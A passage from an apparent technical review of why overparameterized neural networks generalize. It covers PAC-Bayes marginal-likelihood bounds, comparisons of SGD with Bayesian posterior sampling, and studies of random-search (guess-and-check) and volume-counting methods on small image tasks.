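The most informative tests concern learning curves, which show how the test error ε falls as the training set size m grows. In practice, the error often follows a power law, ε ≈ b m^(−α), whose exponent α depends mostly on the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that if the posterior's average error follows such a law with α between 0 and 1, then, under mild conditions, the bound falls with the same exponent.

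The reason is that ln(1/P(S)) adds up the cost of predicting each label from the ones before it. When errors are rare, the cost of predicting the next label after m examples is about equal to the error at that point, b m^(−α). The sum of these costs is about b m^(1−α)/(1 − α), and dividing by m gives

bound ≈ ε / (1 − α)

The bound is higher than the current error because it also averages in the larger errors made with fewer examples. Under an extra assumption about how much the error varies between test points, the bound is 1/(1 − α) times the true error, which is twice the error when α = 0.5. Without that assumption, the bound is still a constant multiple of the error for large training sets.

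The formula also gives an estimate of α from a single training set, using the ratio of the bound to the measured error. Valle-Pérez and Louis found that both this estimate and the slope of the bound correlated well with the exponents of the measured learning curves across the 95 combinations of architecture and data. The absolute values of the slopes were less accurate, which they attribute to expectation propagation. On CIFAR-10, the measured curve did not follow a clean power law when the networks trained on batches of 32 images.

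The bound also reflected some differences between architectures. For 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network. The best version averaged the outputs of neighbouring units ("average pooling"), the next kept only the largest output, and the worst did neither. Among the large modern designs, the bound correlated with the error at 15,000 examples, but the differences were small. Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from SGD or from the approximations.

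Another group, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), reported related evidence in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*. They fitted Gaussian processes to the outputs of untrained networks and computed the probability of the training data under each process. They could use these probabilities to rank the networks by their test error after training.

### A high P(S) does not require simplicity

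Nothing in the bound refers to simplicity. Suppose we fill in a truth table by tossing coins and use a prior that gives it probability 1. If the true rule happens to be that table, P(S) is 1, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 0.001. The bound is this small because the prior matches the target, even though the function is as complex as a function can be.

The argument that simplicity bias explains generalization therefore needs two further premises. The first is that the prior favours simple functions, which the sampling experiments and proofs in earlier sections support for common architectures. The second is that the labels people care about follow simple rules, for which Valle Pérez and colleagues offer only general reasons. The bound shows that the prior suits these image collections, but not that simplicity is the reason.

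The label-corruption test can't settle this either. By a standard inequality, the average of ln(1/P(S)) over uniformly random labels is at least m ln 2 under any prior. So any prior that gives the true labels a high probability, for whatever reason, must give most random labellings a much lower one.

### Can marginal likelihood mislead?

People also use marginal likelihood to choose between models. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that it is a poor guide to this choice. It measures how well the prior predicts the training data, but generalization depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

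The two can differ because the product of probabilities includes predictions made before the model has seen any data. A model with a very broad prior predicts the first few labels badly, and those low probabilities reduce its marginal likelihood even if it learns quickly and predicts the later labels very well.

Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that allows nine frequencies with one that allows three. The larger model contains the true curve and fitted it much better, but its log marginal likelihood was lower, at 28.9 compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. The larger model made better predictions after about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood did not overtake the smaller model's until there were 297.

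They found a similar problem with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the prior kept the weights small, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they made the prior broader, the correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed.

Optimizing the prior can cause the opposite problem. A prior concentrated on one function that has memorized the training set gives P(S) = 1 and can still be wrong on nearly all new inputs. This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes theorem, which requires a prior chosen without looking at the data. Choosing the best of k priors fixed in advance adds ln k to the numerator of the bound. For 1,000 priors and 10,000 examples, this raises the MNIST bound by less than 0.001. But if someone tunes the prior continuously to maximize P(S), the guarantee no longer applies.

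Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It leaves out the probabilities of the first labels and keeps those of the later ones. In their experiments, it correlated better with test accuracy than the full marginal likelihood did.

Others have disputed parts of this criticism. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) argues that PAC-Bayes theorems do guarantee good performance on new data when the marginal likelihood is high, if the inference is done correctly. It calls the debate "far from concluded". The blog post *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"* questions how well the conditional marginal likelihood works in deep learning.

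The theorem and the counterexamples are compatible. The theorem bounds the error of one model whose prior was fixed in advance, and Lotfi and colleagues accept this. Their counterexamples concern the ranking of models, and a model with a smaller bound can have a larger error. The learning-curve formula shows when ranking models by their bounds is likely to fail. If two architectures have the same exponent α, their bounds exceed their errors by the same factor, so the bounds rank them correctly. If the exponents differ, the learning curves can cross, and the bound may still be lower for the architecture that did better on small training sets.

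Their neural network results are also weaker evidence against the estimates of P(S) above than the wave example is. They used the Laplace approximation around one setting of the weights, and they point out that this penalizes networks for having many parameters. Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid that penalty by calculating the probability of the labels directly from the Gaussian process.

### Comparison with other bounds

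Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks compare distributions over weights rather than over functions. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain the first bounds on test error below 100% for networks with more weights than examples. They trained a Gaussian distribution over weights to minimize the bound. Their guarantee applies to networks drawn from that distribution, whether or not SGD resembles Bayesian sampling.

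Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never greater than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them. The gap can be large because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has a huge number of copies in weight space. A Gaussian around one solution leaves out the other copies, so its divergence from the prior is much larger than the full posterior's.

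Compression gives another kind of guarantee. If a trained network can be described in few bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a relatively high probability, and a PAC-Bayes bound follows. The usual methods are to remove weights, store the rest with less precision, or restrict them to a small subspace. A separate 2022 paper led by Sanae Lotfi used compression to obtain the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds at the time. These bounds don't assume that SGD samples from the posterior, but they apply to the compressed network, which usually performs worse than the original.

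Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, dispute that the tightness of these compression bounds explains generalization. A PAC-Bayes bound combines the training error with a penalty for complexity, the KL divergence. The compressed networks made many errors on the training set, and this training error rose towards the test error as the set grew, so most of the bound's value came from the training error. The KL divergence stayed almost constant as the training set grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas the corresponding term in the marginal-likelihood bound grows at a rate that depends on the data. This is how the marginal-likelihood bound reproduces different learning curves.

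The compression bounds remain valid, since the criticism is about explanation. For someone who needs a guarantee for a particular network, they are more useful than the marginal-likelihood bound, which is rigorous only for a learner that few people use.

Zhang and Louis also tested measures computed from the weights of trained networks. One is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. For a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 10^5 with the SGD optimizer and was near 0.1 with Adam, but the test error barely changed. A standard PAC-Bayes measure over weights was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The marginal-likelihood bound correctly ranked two-class versions of these three datasets and followed the slopes of their learning curves.

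However, the marginal-likelihood bound is stable across optimizers only because its calculation never uses the trained network. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound therefore can't reflect how training affects generalization, including through feature learning, the changes that training makes to a network's internal representations. They recommend the bound as a reference point for other measures, and suggest repeating their tests where the Gaussian process is likely to be a poor model, such as when training relies heavily on altered copies of the images. If a measure computed from trained weights followed the test error there and the bound did not, that would be evidence that the prior leaves out something important.

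## Does gradient training find functions as often as the prior predicts?

For small image classifiers, gradient training finds functions roughly as often as the prior predicts. The functions it finds most often are also the most probable under the Bayesian posterior, and the two sets of probabilities usually agree to within a factor of ten. Test errors can still differ by a factor of two or more, and the agreement breaks down when many of the training labels are random.

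The claim compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The posterior probability is P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S). The training probability, P_SGD(f | S), is how often SGD produces f when it starts from random weights and runs until the network fits S.

The error bound in the previous section applies to trained networks only if the two probabilities are close. If they are, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights explain which fitting function a trained network computes, and SGD adds little bias of its own.

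### Why the two could differ

The probability that gradient training finds a function need not equal the function's posterior probability. For the two-input perceptron discussed earlier, with the single training example 11 labelled 1, the posterior probability is 1/2 for OR and 1/4 each for x₁ and x₂.

Half of all random starts already fit this example, and they compute the three functions in the posterior's proportions. In the other half, w₁ + w₂ is negative. Both inputs are 1, so each gradient step raises both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. If the steps are tiny and training stops as soon as the sum turns positive, the weights almost always have opposite signs at that point, so the function is x₁ or x₂. Overall, training ends at OR with a probability of only 1/4, and at x₁ and x₂ with a probability of 3/8 each.

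If training continues with a loss that always rewards a higher score, both weights eventually become positive and the result is always OR. Depending on when training stops, it finds OR either half or twice as often as the posterior predicts.

### Noise and wide minima

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave an early reason to expect a connection in larger networks. Training ends near a minimum of the loss. Around a wide minimum the loss rises slowly, so many nearby weight settings also fit the data. Smith and Le approximate the marginal likelihood from one minimum by

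ln P(S) ≈ −C − ½ Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ)

Here C is the training loss at the minimum plus a penalty on large weights, the λᵢ are the curvatures of this total in different directions, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Minima with lower curvature take up a larger share of the prior's volume.

SGD's random batches add noise to the gradient. Smith and Le estimate the noise's strength as about εN/B, where ε is the learning rate (the step size), N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. They propose that this noise drives the weights out of narrow minima. In their tests on MNIST digits, accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate, as the formula predicts.

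These tests support a link between noise and generalization, but they don't measure how often SGD finds any particular function. Smith and Le also point out that SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, while the usual methods for sampling from a posterior use equally strong noise in all directions.

### A first comparison on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities using their seven-input network and a target function with an LZ complexity of 84. Each training set contained 118 of the 128 truth-table entries, so only 2^10, or 1,024, functions fit it. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training data, so they used Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and a version of SGD that more often chose examples the network had recently got wrong.

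Averaged over many training sets, each function's probability under both training methods agreed closely with its probability under the Gaussian process, though with some scatter.

Part of this agreement is automatic, because both methods give zero probability to any function that doesn't fit the training set. A function that differs from the target on one input fits only the training sets that leave out that input, about 8% of them, and a function that differs on two inputs fits about 0.5%. Both averages therefore have to fall steeply as the number of differences grows.

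The correlation also depended on the standard deviation parameters chosen for the Gaussian process. It was good when they were 10 and much worse when they were 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues called the evidence promising but suspected that SGD might favour flat minima more than random sampling does.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran a much larger comparison. They turned each task into a choice between two classes, such as even and odd digits, and kept the training set fixed. They counted only networks that fitted the training set, so functions differed only in their labels on a small test set. For images they mostly used 10,000 training examples and 100 test examples, which leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions.

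To estimate P_SGD, they typically trained a network 10,000 to a million times, each from a different random start, and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors.

They estimated P_B from the Gaussian process, using a different method for each loss. For squared error, they could sample scores on the test set from an exact posterior and turn them into labels. For cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, they had to approximate P(f) and P(S) by expectation propagation and divide the first by the second.

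The main experiment used MNIST and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. With squared error and a million samples from each method, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^-30.

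Mingard and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM on IMDb film reviews, and a smaller fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. For one convolutional network, SGD and the posterior both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. The table gives other results with squared error. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples, and the last two columns give their total probability under each method.

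| Task | Test error, training | Test error, posterior | Shared functions, training | Shared functions, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 test images | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, 50 test reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, 50 test examples | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels random, 50 test images | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

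The low overlap for film reviews is hard to interpret, because the comparison used only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 draws from the posterior. Two small samples from the same distribution would also each contain many functions missing from the other.

Sample size can't explain the small mismatch in the first row. Both samples contained a million draws, yet 2.3% of the training results were functions missing from the posterior sample, while only 0.04% of the posterior draws were functions missing from the training results. SGD therefore found functions that are rare under the posterior more often than it would have if the two distributions were the same.

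### What "almost" covers

The paper's full title ends with "Well, almost" because how often training finds a function also depends on the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, none of which affect the posterior. The next table shows their effect on the same fully connected network, trained on MNIST with cross-entropy.

| Optimizer | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
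| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop are other variants of SGD that adapt their step sizes. The probabilities with which they found different functions all correlated strongly with the posterior, but Adagrad's error was more than twice RMSprop's. Training for another 64 passes after the first perfect fit lowered Adam's error to about 1.7% and reduced the scatter around the posterior. With squared error as the loss, networks trained on larger batches generalized better instead of worse.

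Changing the architecture, unlike changing the optimizer, affects the posterior as well as the results of training. On Fashion-MNIST, adding max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, cut a convolutional network's error from 2.25% to 1.96%. The best function that training found became more probable under both Adam and the posterior. The prior can therefore help predict which architecture will do better, but not which optimizer will.

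Mingard and colleagues defend the focus on broad agreement by separating the question of why networks with so many parameters generalize at all from the question of how tuning can improve a network that already generalizes. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible labellings of the 100 test images has three errors or fewer, and both SGD and posterior sampling usually produce one of these. The difference between 1% and 3% error is small compared with the 50% error of a typical function that fits the training data. This answers the first question well, but a difference of that size is large for someone choosing between two working networks.

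### Random labels and small training sets

The last row of the first table shows a more serious failure. When 20% of the training labels were random, SGD made more than twice as many test errors as the posterior. It found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

Adagrad's results matched the posterior sample better as the training set grew and the posterior concentrated on fewer functions. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, functions from the sample made up only about 40% of Adagrad's results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reports a related trend, in which the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks with more data.

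Mingard and colleagues explain both patterns by the size of each function's region in weight space. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, far more starting points will probably lead to it, whatever the details of training, but those details can decide the result when the regions are similar in size. The explanation is informal, but it correctly predicts that the match should be worst where the posterior is least concentrated. The evidence is therefore strongest for easy tasks with plenty of clean data. The researchers suggest that the optimizer may matter more in systems with larger errors.

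### How strong is the evidence?

A test set of 100 images covers very little of a function, but larger test sets are impractical because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of training runs needed. Mingard and colleagues checked a second set of 100 images and again found close agreement.

The many functions in the comparison also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Some test images were far harder than others, and the networks made errors on different images almost independently. The probability of a whole labelling was therefore close to the product of the probabilities for single images. If the same few images are about equally hard under SGD and the posterior, the probabilities of hundreds of functions will match.

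The match between SGD and the posterior is closer than similar accuracy alone would produce. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, but it missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's results.

Posterior probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a million runs cover only about six of them, so rare functions remain untested. Mingard and colleagues calculated that the posterior falls roughly exponentially as the number of test errors grows, but that SGD follows the same curve is only their conjecture. The lack of testing matters little for the average error on MNIST, because the shared functions account for nearly all the training results.

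The approximations to the posterior are a bigger problem, especially with cross-entropy. Expectation propagation gave probabilities that were too low, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues had found them too high in their check on ten digits. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for the MNIST network, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. After this correction, the experiments can test whether the two methods rank functions alike, but not whether the probabilities are equal. The squared-error experiments avoid this problem, though they still assume infinite width. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks when they sampled networks of finite width.

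Mingard and colleagues avoided both approximations in one experiment by drawing 10^10 random seven-input networks and keeping those that fitted 32 entries of a target's truth table. This gives samples from the true posterior. Across seven targets, the posterior probabilities of functions were of the same order of magnitude as their probabilities under SGD. With cross-entropy, SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as it appeared in the posterior samples. A factor of two is tiny on a scale of 39 orders of magnitude, but it can noticeably change the average test error when one function dominates. All the targets were fairly simple, because random networks would almost never have fitted complex ones.

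### A theory of long training

If the noise in gradient descent were equally strong in every direction, the weights would eventually settle into a distribution equivalent to a Bayesian posterior. But SGD's noise is uneven, and reaching that distribution could take impractically long.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some spaces are easier to reach than others. With a friction constant set to 1, they derive a final density of weights proportional to exp(−L/D) in a region where the diffusion rate D is roughly constant and L is the average training loss. The likelihood in a Bayesian posterior is exp(−mL) for m training examples. Both expressions favour low loss, but they can differ in how strongly, and SGD may hardly ever reach some regions that the posterior includes.

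Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that this explains the match that Mingard and colleagues observed. However, the theory assumes large batches and long training, while most of those experiments stopped at the first perfect fit, some with batches of only 32. The theory fits better with the finding that extra training brought the probabilities closer to the posterior.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

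Counting how often training finds each function works only if training finds the same function repeatedly, so it can't be used for language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates how much of the weight space around one trained network gives nearly the same behaviour.

They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01. They record the distance r and repeat this for many directions. For a network with n weights, the volume of the region is

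V = cₙ × (average of rⁿ)

where cₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. In practice, they weight each point by the Gaussian distribution of starting weights, so the result is the probability that a random network falls in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate it at about one in 10^360,000,000.

The power n makes the volume very difficult to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,300 times as much. A few rare directions hold nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using records of gradient sizes that the Adam optimizer already keeps, and then correct for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimates considerably, which is an improvement because a large overestimate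 is extremely unlikely. They don't know how far the new estimates still fall below the true volume.

They used the method to compare two convolutional networks with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the training data well, but the poisoned one generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was also smaller when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, on which the two networks performed equally well. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

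This supports the idea that solutions that generalize well fill more of weight space. But it doesn't show that SGD chooses solutions by volume, because the altered loss pushed the poisoned network towards a solution that generalizes badly. The method also measures only the region around a single setting of the weights. It leaves out distant settings that compute the same function, so the result is not P(f). Both volumes are probably underestimates, and the comparison could be misleading if one is off by much more than the other.

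Scherlis and Belrose set out what a full test would need. Let A and B be two regions of weight space with low training loss. Then

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[V(A)/V(B)] + ln[D(A)/D(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume under the starting distribution, and D is the probability of ending there per unit of that volume. If training sampled exactly from the posterior, the last term would be zero for regions with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent settles much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. They consider it more plausible that training is fair between separate regions but uneven within each one.

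Their experiments estimate only the volumes. They suggest measuring P directly by estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, but they have not yet done this.

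## Do networks found by random search generalize as well as trained ones?

In most direct comparisons, networks found by random search generalize worse than trained ones, but much better than chance. The simplest way to find such a network, which researchers call guess-and-check, is to redraw all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. This gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior of a finite-width network, so it avoids the infinite-width approximation behind most of the comparisons in the previous section.

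Guess-and-check tests the volume hypothesis, the claim that weights that generalize well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. Volume here means probability under the random draw. If the claim is true, almost any method that reaches a perfect fit should generalize, and SGD does not need its own bias toward solutions that generalize.

Random search needs too many draws to be tested directly on more than a few dozen training examples. Coin tosses match n two-class labels with probability 2^-n, which is one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. Random networks can have a higher chance of matching labels that follow a simple pattern, but the number of draws needed still grows rapidly with n.

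### Sixteen handwritten digits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, where they compared guess-and-check with SGD on small image tasks. Because a ReLU network that already fits the training data can lower its loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any predicted label, they divided each network's scores by the product of the sizes of its layers' weights. At equal normalized loss, random and trained networks had similar test accuracy. They concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

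Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this similarity to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. With each method, they collected 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that correctly classified all 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that people normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network never changes the labels it predicts.

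Large starting weights produce large scores, so once such a network gets its last training example right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. SGD then practically stops, even though the boundary between the two classes is still close to some of the training images. This early stop explains only part of the difference. After a single pass through the data from good starting weights, networks trained with SGD had normalized losses comparable to those of the random networks, but at equal loss they were more accurate.

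Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training raised their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reached from an ordinary start. So even among weights that fit the training data, SGD moves towards networks that generalize better. Most of the training runs in the previous section stopped at the first perfect fit, so this effect could have had little influence on them.

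### Wider and deeper networks

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves as networks get wider. Peleg and Hein found that this depends on how the loss is normalized. With the original normalization, accuracy at a fixed loss rose with width. But accuracy fell with width when they divided the scores by the score's steepest slope found on the training and test images. They therefore relied on the average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data.

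One study varied the width of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at most 32 training examples. Wider networks had higher test accuracy when trained with SGD. With guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, width had little effect on test accuracy or on the chance that a draw fit the data. The Gaussian process limit also suggests that width should matter little for random networks, since widening an already wide network barely changes its prior over functions. In these experiments, the benefit of width therefore came from training.

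Adding layers lowered the accuracy of networks found by guess-and-check, while the accuracy of networks trained with SGD either fell or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they limit the conclusion to very small training sets, because deep networks are known to do well with plenty of data.

### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

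Larger training sets require a way to estimate volumes without waiting for random sampling to find a network that fits the data. Wang and Landau published such a method in 2001 to estimate how many states of a physical system have each energy. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko apply it to networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so its counts add up to 2^75,958, or about 10^22,866.

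The algorithm walks at random through the weight settings and corrects its estimate of g along the way:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and a correction factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise keep the old weights.
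4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and record a visit to that pair.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the record, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Without step 3, the walk would spend nearly all its time among the most numerous networks, which are bad at the task. Step 3 makes the walk less likely to move to common pairs. If the estimate for the new pair is ten times the estimate for the current one, the walk accepts the move with probability one in ten. With exact estimates, the walk would visit every pair equally often. Step 4 moves the estimates toward the exact values, because each visit raises the estimate for the current pair and makes a return less likely. The final counts are correct only up to a common factor, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that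 fit the training data perfectly.

To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. The number of networks falls so steeply on both sides of this peak that guess-and-check would almost certainly return a network with a test accuracy close to it. The researchers found the range by trial and error, so they would have missed a separate peak far outside it.

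### Random networks that beat trained ones

An earlier study using the Wang-Landau method, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), found the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. It used 40 training points that form two spiral arms, and networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. At the same training loss, the average network by volume had a test accuracy of 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam.

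Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to larger tasks with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating moving atoms. They treated the weights as positions and moved them using the gradient of the loss. This explores the space faster than random flips but still estimates volume. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume often matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of volume. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks, and in one of the examples the advantage disappears once the network is wide enough.

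Narrow networks are probably a large part of the explanation. Zhang's had between 116 and 258 parameters, and the one Yang and colleagues used for MNIST had 362. Peleg and Hein's results show that SGD does worse in narrow networks, even when these contain good solutions. Their narrowest network generalized well after training on 400 examples, so suitable weights existed, but SGD did not find them from a small training set. Some of Zhang's networks also needed more training. Increasing it from 2,000 to 5,000 passes through the data raised their test accuracy by two to four points.

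The same group reports an even larger advantage for tasks that show grokking, in which a network fits the training data long before it generalizes. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. On this account, the loss falls so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that doesn't generalize.

Volume may also affect how well a network keeps what it has learned. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 67 without any test errors, one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the other found by volume sampling. They then trained both to memorize 500 further examples with random inputs and labels. Accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network but only to about 95% for the sampled one. They repeated this later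 training ten times, but used only one network from each method.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein's comparisons with guess-and-check used at most 32 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues used more. To test this explanation, Pakman and colleagues counted networks that fit 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes. The table compares the results for their base network on MNIST with those of gradient descent using the full training set at every step.

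| Training images | Test accuracy, random search | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

They repeated this for three networks and two image collections, with both full-batch and small-batch training, for a total of twelve series. The gap narrowed in all twelve between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images it widened in four, three of which involved the deeper network. At 600 images, random search was still 5.4 to 13.5 points behind, and it did not score higher in any of the 36 comparisons.

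The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the base network found by random search made 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained one with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this ratio it fell further behind. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the same network dropped from 1.7 to 1.4, which is better evidence that it was catching up.

The comparison also depends on how well the networks are trained, as it did in the dispute over 16 digits. Gradient descent makes small changes to weights, which isn't possible when they can only be −1 or +1, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which adjusts real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the output. With 600 MNIST images, the base network reached 88.5% accuracy when trained on the full batch and 81.7% when trained on small batches. Using small batches therefore halved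 the gap between the trained network and random search.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang found an advantage for random networks with only 40 training points, and the MNIST test by Yang and colleagues used 250 images. Pakman and colleagues used 300, and their random networks were still 6 to 17 points behind. The studies also differ in network size and weight type. But the large MNIST comparison in the previous section does fit the trend. With 10,000 images, posterior sampling made slightly fewer errors than SGD, though that result relied on the infinite-width approximation.

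The random networks also became more alike as the training set grew, with the peak in the number of fitting networks becoming sharper in every case. Pakman and colleagues relate this to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), which concerns how the volume of regions with low training loss depends on the amount of data. That volume is different from the share of the fitting volume that generalizes well. An extra training example can only shrink the volume of weights that fit all the data, but random search improves only if the bad solutions lose a larger fraction of their volume than the good ones.

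### How many examples does random search need?

Bad solutions lose volume faster, and a short argument shows how many examples guess-and-check needs. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some network, which they call the teacher, computes the true rule exactly. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher.

Suppose someone draws the whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the teacher's function appears within the first (1/p) ln(2/δ) draws. That function fits every possible training set, so guess-and-check stops when it reaches it or earlier. The network it chooses therefore comes from a list of (1/p) ln(2/δ) networks that was fixed before seeing the data.

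As in the earlier bounds, a function with an error of at least ε fits N independent examples by luck with probability at most e^(−εN). The probability that any such function on the list fits is therefore at most

(1/p) ln(2/δ) e^(−εN)

Setting this equal to δ/2 gives the number of examples that keeps the total risk of failure below δ:

N = [ln(1/p) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ)] / ε

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version with slightly different small terms. The main term is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the teacher's function. Even if p is 10^-100, far too small to find the function by chance, about 2,350 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence.

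The marginal likelihood P(S) from the PAC-Bayes bound is at least p, because the teacher is one of the functions that fit the data. A bound that uses P(S) can therefore be tighter. But p depends only on the rule and the architecture, so one can bound it before seeing any data.

### Narrow teachers

The count of spare weights described earlier gives a lower limit on p. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and three possible values per weight has 101,000 weights. If a teacher with five hidden units computes the rule, a random network matches the teacher when 1,500 of those weights have the right values. Guess-and-check then needs about 17,000 examples for an error below 10%, while the classical bound, which counts every setting of the weights, requires 1.1 million.

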